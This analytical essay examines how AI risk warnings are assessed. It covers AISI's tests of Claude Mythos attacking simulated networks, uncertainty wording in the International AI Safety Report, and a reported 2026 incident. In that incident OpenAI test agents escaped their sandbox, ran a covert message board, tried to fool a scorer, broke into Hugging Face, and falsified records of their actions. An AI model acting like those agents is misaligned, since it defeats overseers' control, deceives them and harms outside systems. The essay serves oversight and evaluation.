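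Epoch was much less certain that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Among 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program, and AISLE has commercial reasons to play down the model's importance.

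The result from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, was more damaging. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and earlier tools may have left little to find. A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same code and the same budget, which would separate the models' skill from the money spent on the search.

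### What the UK institute's test found

AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with older models on the same tests. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out this advantage in its commentary *That Mythos moment*.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

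Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which AISI's paper on both networks, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts leave wide margins:

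| Version tested | Full attacks on The Last Ones | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, reported in April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint, reported in May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by three or more successes about 18% of the time when they had nine successes in total. This result alone is weak evidence of improvement, but the success on Cooling Tower strengthens it.

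The dates of AISI's posts are misleading, though. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that partners received on 7 April, and attributes the Cooling Tower success to the stronger one. AISI's April post therefore understated the abilities of the model partners already had, and its May post described a model that companies had been using for weeks. Confusion between the versions also explains part of the dispute about hype. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early Mythos, so people who called the two models equal were often right about the version they had in mind. An agreement on outside testing should require the developer to provide the version it plans to release and any later version that performs much better.

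### Defended networks

In the April test, the testers told Mythos Preview to attack a simulated network. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulated network was undefended, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested it on one. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* correctly treated the question as open.

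A calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose that defenders have a chance *d* of noticing each step, that the steps are independent, and that noticing one ends the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 unseen is

*(1 − d)³².*

If *d* is 1%, an attacker gets through 72% of the time. At 5% the figure falls to 19%, and at 10% to 3%. Multiplied by the newer version's 60% success rate, these become about 43%, 12% and 2%. These are not forecasts, because a real defender may notice an intruder and react too slowly, and an attacker may find a shorter route. But the same test result is compatible with very different levels of danger to companies, depending on *d*, which the test left out.

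Later tests added some defences. In September the consultancy Booz Allen scored nine American and nine Chinese models on their ability to analyse software and get through a defended network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end. The ranking depended on running the models without the supporting software that attackers would normally add. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so this warning also comes from an interested party. AISI's Zero Energy test in December is stronger evidence about hardened networks, but it used OpenAI's models and still had no human defenders.

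Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found a mistake in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can help insiders find faults in a defended system, but an outside attacker would have to find them without the insiders' knowledge of the system and without being noticed.

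### How much to trust an interested party

A warning is good evidence if its author would have been unlikely to give it had it been false. In numbers,

*odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if true ÷ chance of the warning if false).*

In an invented example, a reader gives a new claim about AI a 30% chance of being true. A neutral laboratory would announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, so an announcement raises the probability to 79%. A company that profits from the claim might announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false, so its announcement raises the probability only to 46%. If an outside test of the company's claim then gives a positive result that is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 81%. The example shows why an interested party's warning is still evidence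 and why one good test can make up for the conflict of interest.

The essay *Against credulous AI hype* recommends reading announcements of new models as advertising, while accepting that not everything in them is false. That is a sensible starting point, but Anthropic's interests don't point the same way on every claim:

| Claim | What Anthropic gains or loses if people believe it |
|---|---|
| Attackers tricked Claude into helping them | Loses: its safeguards look weak |
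| Claude made up some of its results | Loses: its product looks unreliable |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the work | Gains: its agent looks powerful; loses: regulators may take an interest |
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Gains: the claim supports its call for an American lead in AI |
| Mythos is exceptionally good at hacking | Gains: attention and customers; loses: pressure to restrict sales |

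The first two claims deserve more trust than the others, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. Anthropic has an explicit interest in the fourth. It used the Mythos announcement to argue that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", so evidence for the attribution should come from someone else.

Anthropic also backed its warning about Mythos by limiting access to partners, which cost it money. A company that only wanted publicity could have praised the model and sold it to everyone. The sacrifice was partial, though, because scarcity attracts attention and partners would pay once their credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote.

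Under the cost-loss rule, a company that read the GTG-1002 report could reasonably review its passwords and access records the same day, because the review takes little effort and is useful even if Anthropic exaggerated. A government considering sanctions against China would need far more evidence than the report contains.

### Evidence for trusted examiners

AISI could check the claims about Mythos because it could run the model repeatedly. Nobody can rerun an espionage campaign, but an examiner could inspect its records under a confidentiality agreement. For GTG-1002, three kinds of records would help most.

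An examiner could draw a random sample of actions from the operation's activity logs and decide whether a person or the model chose each one. If the model chose 85% of all the actions, an estimate from 400 independently sampled actions would usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of that share. This would test the 80 to 90% figure for activity on Claude, but not for work the attackers did elsewhere. The examiner has to choose the sample, because a company could otherwise select the most impressive sessions.

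**Victims' records.** If Claude's logs show an attempt to enter a server at a certain minute, the server's own log should show it too. These records matter more than anything Anthropic could provide from its own systems, because Anthropic doesn't control them. Even two or three matches, at organisations the examiner picked, would be strong evidence that the break-ins happened.

Payment details, network addresses and working hours could all point to the group behind a break-in, but attackers can fake them. Examiners should state their confidence about who was responsible separately from their confidence that the break-in happened, so that strong proof of the break-in doesn't make a guess about the culprit seem more certain than it is.

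The examiner could then publish one line on each question without naming a victim or revealing a method of detection. Anthropic could also have published a hash of its logs in November 2025. An examiner could then check a year later whether anyone had changed the logs since, but not whether they were complete when the hash was made.

Anthropic has already done something similar when discussing whether AI was speeding up its own research. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* records that Anthropic admitted its most direct evidence was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", and gave outside reviewers more detail. Readers can rely on such reviewers only if they know who chose them and whether the reviewers may disagree in public. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and a confidential review with the same condition would let the developer decide whether bad findings were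 published.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also examine disputed warnings, as long as developers can't choose its experts or block its findings. Choosing experts is especially difficult when the accusation is against a state. American and British examiners might satisfy most of the companies that GTG-1002 attacked, but Beijing would have an easy reason to dismiss them.

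## How the International AI Safety Report states disagreement

Checking a single warning, such as Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, requires access to private records. The *International AI Safety Report* instead reviews published research on general-purpose AI, including what companies and national institutes release, and tells governments which findings are well supported and which are disputed. It presents no tests of its own and recommends no policies. Governments with opposing views on AI are meant to use the same text, so the wording of each dispute matters.

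### Who writes it

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present asked for a shared evidence base. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition and AISI houses its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. AISI therefore helps to run the process in which the writers assess its test results, along with those of other bodies.

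More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report and have full discretion over it, though the chair has final responsibility. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although American companies built many of the models under discussion.

Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the nominated advisers, to a group of senior researchers, and to civil society organisations and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept.

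The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives governments much more control. Their delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. No government can block a sentence in the AI report, which saves time and lets the writers describe dangers that a state might prefer to leave out. But because governments haven't agreed to the text, one that dislikes a finding can truthfully say it only nominated an adviser.

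An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. In October 2025 the team published a short update, arguing that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Another update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it as *Second key update* (2025).

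The second full edition came out in February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. By December 2026 its newest evidence was a year old, which is a long time given how fast AI cyber skills have improved in AISI's measurements.

### How climate scientists grade their findings

The IPCC has had longer to work on its wording. Its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) explains that its three working groups used different scales for uncertainty in an earlier round of reports. One graded only the evidence and the agreement among studies, another relied mostly on probabilities, and the third mixed probabilities with ratings of confidence. Readers could not easily compare findings across volumes.

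*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three groups a common scheme. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence on a five-level scale from very low to very high. No fixed formula converts the ratings into a confidence level. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from a Canadian climate assessment that adopted the scheme, mentions "fuzzy boundaries" between the levels. Authors also have to explain how they reached each rating, so readers can trace it back to the studies.

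Likelihood is a separate scale, on which each word stands for a range of probabilities:

| Word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Climate authors normally use these words only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence. The two scales measure different things. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has good evidence for that number.

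The International AI Safety Report relies on ordinary phrases such as "plausible", "likely" and "some experts". These are easy to read, but one minister can take "plausible" to mean 5% and another 50%, and both will believe they have understood it.

### Progress to 2030

For the pace of AI progress, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios that the OECD developed, each with a historical parallel:

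| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work with a computer and correct some of their own errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month | Computing power on chips over five decades |
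| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work, and revise their own plans | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios are useful because they include possible causes that officials can watch for. Progress might stall if investment fell or larger training runs stopped producing useful gains, and it might accelerate if AI began to contribute heavily to AI research. But all four scenarios are described as plausible and none is given a probability, so a government can't tell how much to spend on preparing for any one of them.

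The range of expert views on future progress has also stayed wide. *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024) says that in the interim version, to which Okolo contributed, experts differed on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Two years later, the report's range ran from a standstill to dramatic acceleration. This may partly reflect honest uncertainty, but a format that lists every defensible view will show a wide range even if most experts have moved towards one end. Readers could see such a shift only if the report gave numbers. AISI's Zero Energy results have since provided evidence against an immediate stall.

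### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They write that opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

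The most helpful part of the chapter splits the question. For control to be lost, AI systems must have the ability to undermine it, must tend to use that ability, and must work in a setting that gives them the opportunity. As a rough calculation,

*probability of loss of control = ability × tendency × opportunity,*

where each factor is a probability that assumes the factors before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert estimates 40%, 50% and 50%, and another estimates 40%, 1% and 50%. Their answers are 10% and 0.2%, so they look hopelessly far apart. Yet they agree about two of the three factors, and research on how models behave when they have a choice could narrow the gap. Better tests of ability would do nothing for it.

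The International AI Safety Report does not give numerical estimates for each factor, and its "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a few dissenters. Governments would learn more from a poll of the contributors, with a range for each factor, than from another paragraph of careful prose. The numbers would be rough, and a body that published them would have to say so each time.

Some of the chapter was soon out of date. It says that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible" and describes agents that lose track of their progress on longer tasks. Within six months of publication, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in was not a loss of control in the report's sense, and the chapter could not have used evidence that did not yet exist. However, a statement about "current systems" needs an expiry date or at least a list of the models it covers, because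 officials keep quoting it long after those systems have been replaced.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models scored well on tests relevant to biological weapons, but that evidence about their practical effect was weak. One model had done better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, but it was unclear how much this would help someone who still had to obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult steps by hand. Studying AI help with weapons could also break national security law or a treaty, so researchers test people on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

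The largest such trial appeared on 18 February 2026, too late for the new edition. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody told participants which materials to choose or how to use the equipment, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had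 used AI.

The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

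Either "AI gave novices no advantage" or "AI got novices further at almost every step" would be an honest summary of this trial. The headline comparison is weak evidence either way because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

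The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Participants used models from mid-2025 and a few newer ones released before the trial ended in August. Models have improved since then, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so more skilled users might have gained more. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

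### Grading the biological claim

"AI helps novices make biological weapons" is too broad to grade. Under the IPCC's scheme an author would first have to break it into narrower claims, and that already removes some of the dispute. One reasonable grading of three such claims is:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of 2025 helped non-experts to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus | Medium: AISI found a large effect in a controlled study; smaller studies of older models found little or none | Medium | Medium |
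| The models of mid-2025 made a novice more likely to complete a typical laboratory task | Limited: one trial with few successes | Medium | Low |
| The models of late 2026 would enable a novice to complete the whole sequence | Limited: test scores and extrapolation, no direct trial | Low | Very low |

The middle claim shows why confidence and likelihood need separate scales. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. That probability falls within the IPCC's range for "likely". But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, and it rests on a single trial. An IPCC author with low confidence in the evidence would normally avoid the word "likely" and report the estimate with its limits.

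"Very low confidence" in the last row means that nobody has good evidence about the size of the danger, not that the danger is improbable. Under the cost-loss rule, a government could still decide that screening synthetic DNA orders is worth the money, because it costs little compared with an epidemic.

### Whose forecast to believe

Forecasts from well-informed people differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected automated coders between about 2028 and 2030. An automated coder could take over all the programming at a leading AI company.

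These forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest, because they concern different events. The institute's definition of general intelligence is demanding: AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Its date also assumes that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives a rough probability of arrival by 2050 of

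*0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.*

A newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI in 2050" has left out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century.

The main disagreement is over what happens after AI takes over the coding. General intelligence could follow within a few years if automated coders greatly speed up AI research, or take decades if experiments, chips and human judgement remain bottlenecks. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, so results on projects of that length would be a good indicator to watch.

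Some forecasts have already failed. Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave AI even odds of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The experts evidently underestimated how fast AI would improve on mathematics tests, but this doesn't establish that they are underestimating how fast it will improve at the work of lawyers or managers, which is much harder to score.

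In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability deserves weight in policy if it comes from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. They say estimates of the risk of human extinction through AI have neither basis and are personal judgements expressed as numbers. In their view, a good record on elections or wars doesn't show that a forecaster can judge the risk of rare catastrophes, and nobody can test that ability.

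A small calculation supports them on that last point. Suppose one forecaster puts a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After ten years without one, the evidence favours the lower forecast by only

*(0.999 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 to 1.*

A decade of observation would hardly begin to separate two people who differ by a factor of ten.

The reply is that governments make such judgements even when they don't write them down, because a government that takes no precaution has acted as if the probability were below some level. A written number at least lets others challenge the judgement. A decision also doesn't always require an accurate number. Under the cost-loss rule, both forecasters should support a precaution that costs less than a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, and both should reject one that costs more than a hundredth. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the cost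 is between those two amounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should present a 5% chance of extinction as a measurement. Their argument is much weaker against forecasts of capabilities, such as whether a model will pass a named test by a given date, because these can be checked when the date arrives. A warning body could publish forecasts of that type, record how accurate they were, and give ranges for the rest.

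### What critics say about the report

A text with over 100 contributors may soften its warnings until nobody objects. The process partly guards against this because the writers don't need unanimity and no government can veto a passage. Reviewers can still mute the warnings, and companies review what the writers say about them. Bengio speaks more bluntly in his own name. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that progress on managing the risks lagged far behind progress in AI. Readers could judge any softening if the writers published every review comment with their reply, as the IPCC does.

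Others complain that the scope favours extreme dangers. The 2026 edition concentrates on what Bengio and colleagues call "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the 2025 edition covered. For the interim version, Okolo wrote about bias and about languages that AI serves badly, and she considers both topics essential to the global debate. Bengio and colleagues answer that evidence is thinnest at the frontier and that a UN panel assesses the wider effects. The 2026 edition still covers fraud, sexual images made without consent, and jobs. The narrower scope is defensible as long as governments do not treat the report as a complete list of AI risks.

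The choice of authors is harder to defend. The chair has warned of AI catastrophe for years and has the final say over the text. Most of the writers work at universities and research groups in North America or Europe, several of which specialise in AI safety. The team also includes sceptics, with Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. That makes a one-sided text less likely, but readers can't see how often the sceptics lost an argument. Named dissents, which the rules of WHO's influenza review allowed, would fix this with few drawbacks.

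### A fast report and a slow one

In 2024, before the UN had settled on its own process, a workshop of specialists considered how to divide the work of assessing AI's risks. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) concluded that no single body could do all of it. Including every country builds political support but makes an assessment slower and less focused. Accepting only peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

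Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, with member states closely involved so that governments would feel bound by its conclusions. Independent scientists would write a narrower one each year on the risks of the most advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the yearly report. The network of national AI institutes had an uncertain future. The OECD has a good record with similar work but a limited membership. The International Science Council is less politically contentious but has weaker funding. They recommended that Britain continue its process until one of the three took over. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, supports the same division and suggests that the yearly report could feed into the UN's work.

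The International AI Safety Report still comes out yearly with a British secretariat, and it has narrowed its scope, partly to complement the UN panel. Neither it nor the UN panel's report provides what an early-warning system needs most, which is an answer within days when someone disputes a new claim. Even the safety report's two updates in 2025 came nine and ten months after its first edition.

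Pouget and colleagues also suggested that the two processes share advisers and staff, but not so closely that one slows the other. The processes now share a leader, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This makes coordination easier, but it also makes the two reports less independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

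## The UN scientific panel and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs got its first urgent case two weeks after publishing its first report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. The panel published an assessment 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By then OpenAI, an outside team and many commentators had given their own accounts and disagreed about what the incident meant.

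### Forty experts and no inspectors

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. An open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, TradeArabia reports. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", according to Euronews (2026).

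The panel's members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. They are asked to set out where scientists agree and disagree about non-military AI, and to inform policy without prescribing it. UN staff support the work, but nobody at the UN approves the findings, so the members are freer in this respect than the IPCC's authors. But the panel can't enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. Many of the records it would need belong to American companies, and it can't count on help from the US government, which voted against appointing the panel's members.

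The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report should inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Between annual reports, the panel writes thematic briefs on fast-moving issues.

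It is less clear how the panel's 40 members decide what goes into their texts. Their mandate requires them to record disagreements, but the press release for their first brief doesn't say whether all of them backed it or how a member could dissent. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel has not explained how it secures and demonstrates the independence on which its value depends. Named dissents would help here, as they would in the International AI Safety Report.

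### From a stray message to a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone and offline. More of them began using the store as a message board, and some found ways to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. In early July, the agents' heavy activity knocked the store offline, and security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

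By 8 July agents had set up a new board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check how the codes had been obtained. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July to look for information on how the scoring worked.

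OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, with some from GPT-5.6 Sol. No person directed the individual steps.

The known damage at Hugging Face was small. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* cites Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. The agents went further inside OpenAI. They had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert finally led staff to discover them.

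| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the message board and the internet | About 50 before |
| 1 July | The UN panel publishes its preliminary report | 15 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 41 |
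| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 67 |

On 1 July, the panel warned that safeguards were falling behind. The best evidence for this had by then been inside OpenAI for about five weeks, but even OpenAI's leaders had not connected the separate pieces. A panel that relies on published research could not have found it.

For the first 41 of the 67 days, the panel had no detailed account from OpenAI or METR. It then took 26 days to publish its own assessment, which is fast for a scientific body. Earlier access to the records could therefore have saved more time than faster writing could.

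The agents' misconduct inside OpenAI began in May, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days in July. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) wrongly places the hack "between May and July", as does *ONU alerta* (2026), from the Chilean outlet Cooperativa.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Much of the brief's outside evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller dataset after they reported gaps.

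The investigators received the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, though every case the investigators saw was a small test.

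Nobody could read all of this in six days, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as "often-unreliable". METR's classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, but a model may overlook in a transcript what it tends to overlook in its own work. A model from another developer would have been a useful check.

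OpenAI chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR. This scope left out the first signs in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, the quality of its safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

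METR also admits to a conflict of interest of its own. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. This affected its judgement when drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Such a bias would make the report milder, so readers can trust its damaging findings more than its reassuring ones.

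The two accounts of 26 August differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says a primary reason was to look up solutions online, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Many agents already had their codes, as OpenAI's post also reports, which supports METR's conclusion. The difference matters because looking up an answer is ordinary cheating, while studying a scorer to fool it is an attempt to defeat oversight.

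The evidence for the break-in itself is better than it was for Anthropic's espionage report, because the victim, Hugging Face, also kept records. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and METR found the same date in the agents' transcripts.

### The brief as an assessment

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that presents the brief, panel members drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. They did not investigate the incident themselves. METR's data came from OpenAI, so almost everything the panel knew about the incident, apart from Hugging Face's statements, originated with OpenAI. The brief, METR's report and OpenAI's report therefore rely largely on the same evidence, and a government that treats them as three independent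 sources will overestimate how well their findings are corroborated.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The incident qualifies if one of these failures is enough, because OpenAI neither directed nor constrained its agents for several days in July, but not if all three are required, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the security alert. The International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, and the incident clearly does not meet it. Officials who compare the two texts should check which definition each one uses, especially as Bengio has a leading role in both.

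Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with what the system's users or makers intend; the capability to pursue it; and an environment that allows it. These closely match the tendency, ability and opportunity in the International AI Safety Report. He concludes that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The break-in shows that the agents had the capability. OpenAI has admitted that the environment allowed it, since the agents could reach the internet and the company's monitors were not running on these tests. Most of the argument is about whether the agents had a misaligned goal.

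The incident shows that the three conditions can occur together, but not that they can do so at the strength a catastrophe would need. Agents that can break into a company are still a long way from being able to resist being switched off by people who have noticed them.

Perhaps for this reason, the panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Its caution is fair, because one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate. But the panel could have made forecasts that can be checked later, such as the chance that another developer will report a similar break-in within a year. It had some basis for that forecast, since 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* counts disclosures from two other laboratories after OpenAI's.

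The panel also lists options without recommending any. It looks at how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, including by reporting incidents, and notes that no single organisation or country sees enough AI failures to recognise every pattern. Its mandate bars it from prescribing policy, but not from stating facts about what works. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Ministers would have learned more from an assessment of that claim than from a list of practices in other industries, and the assessment wouldn't have been a recommendation.

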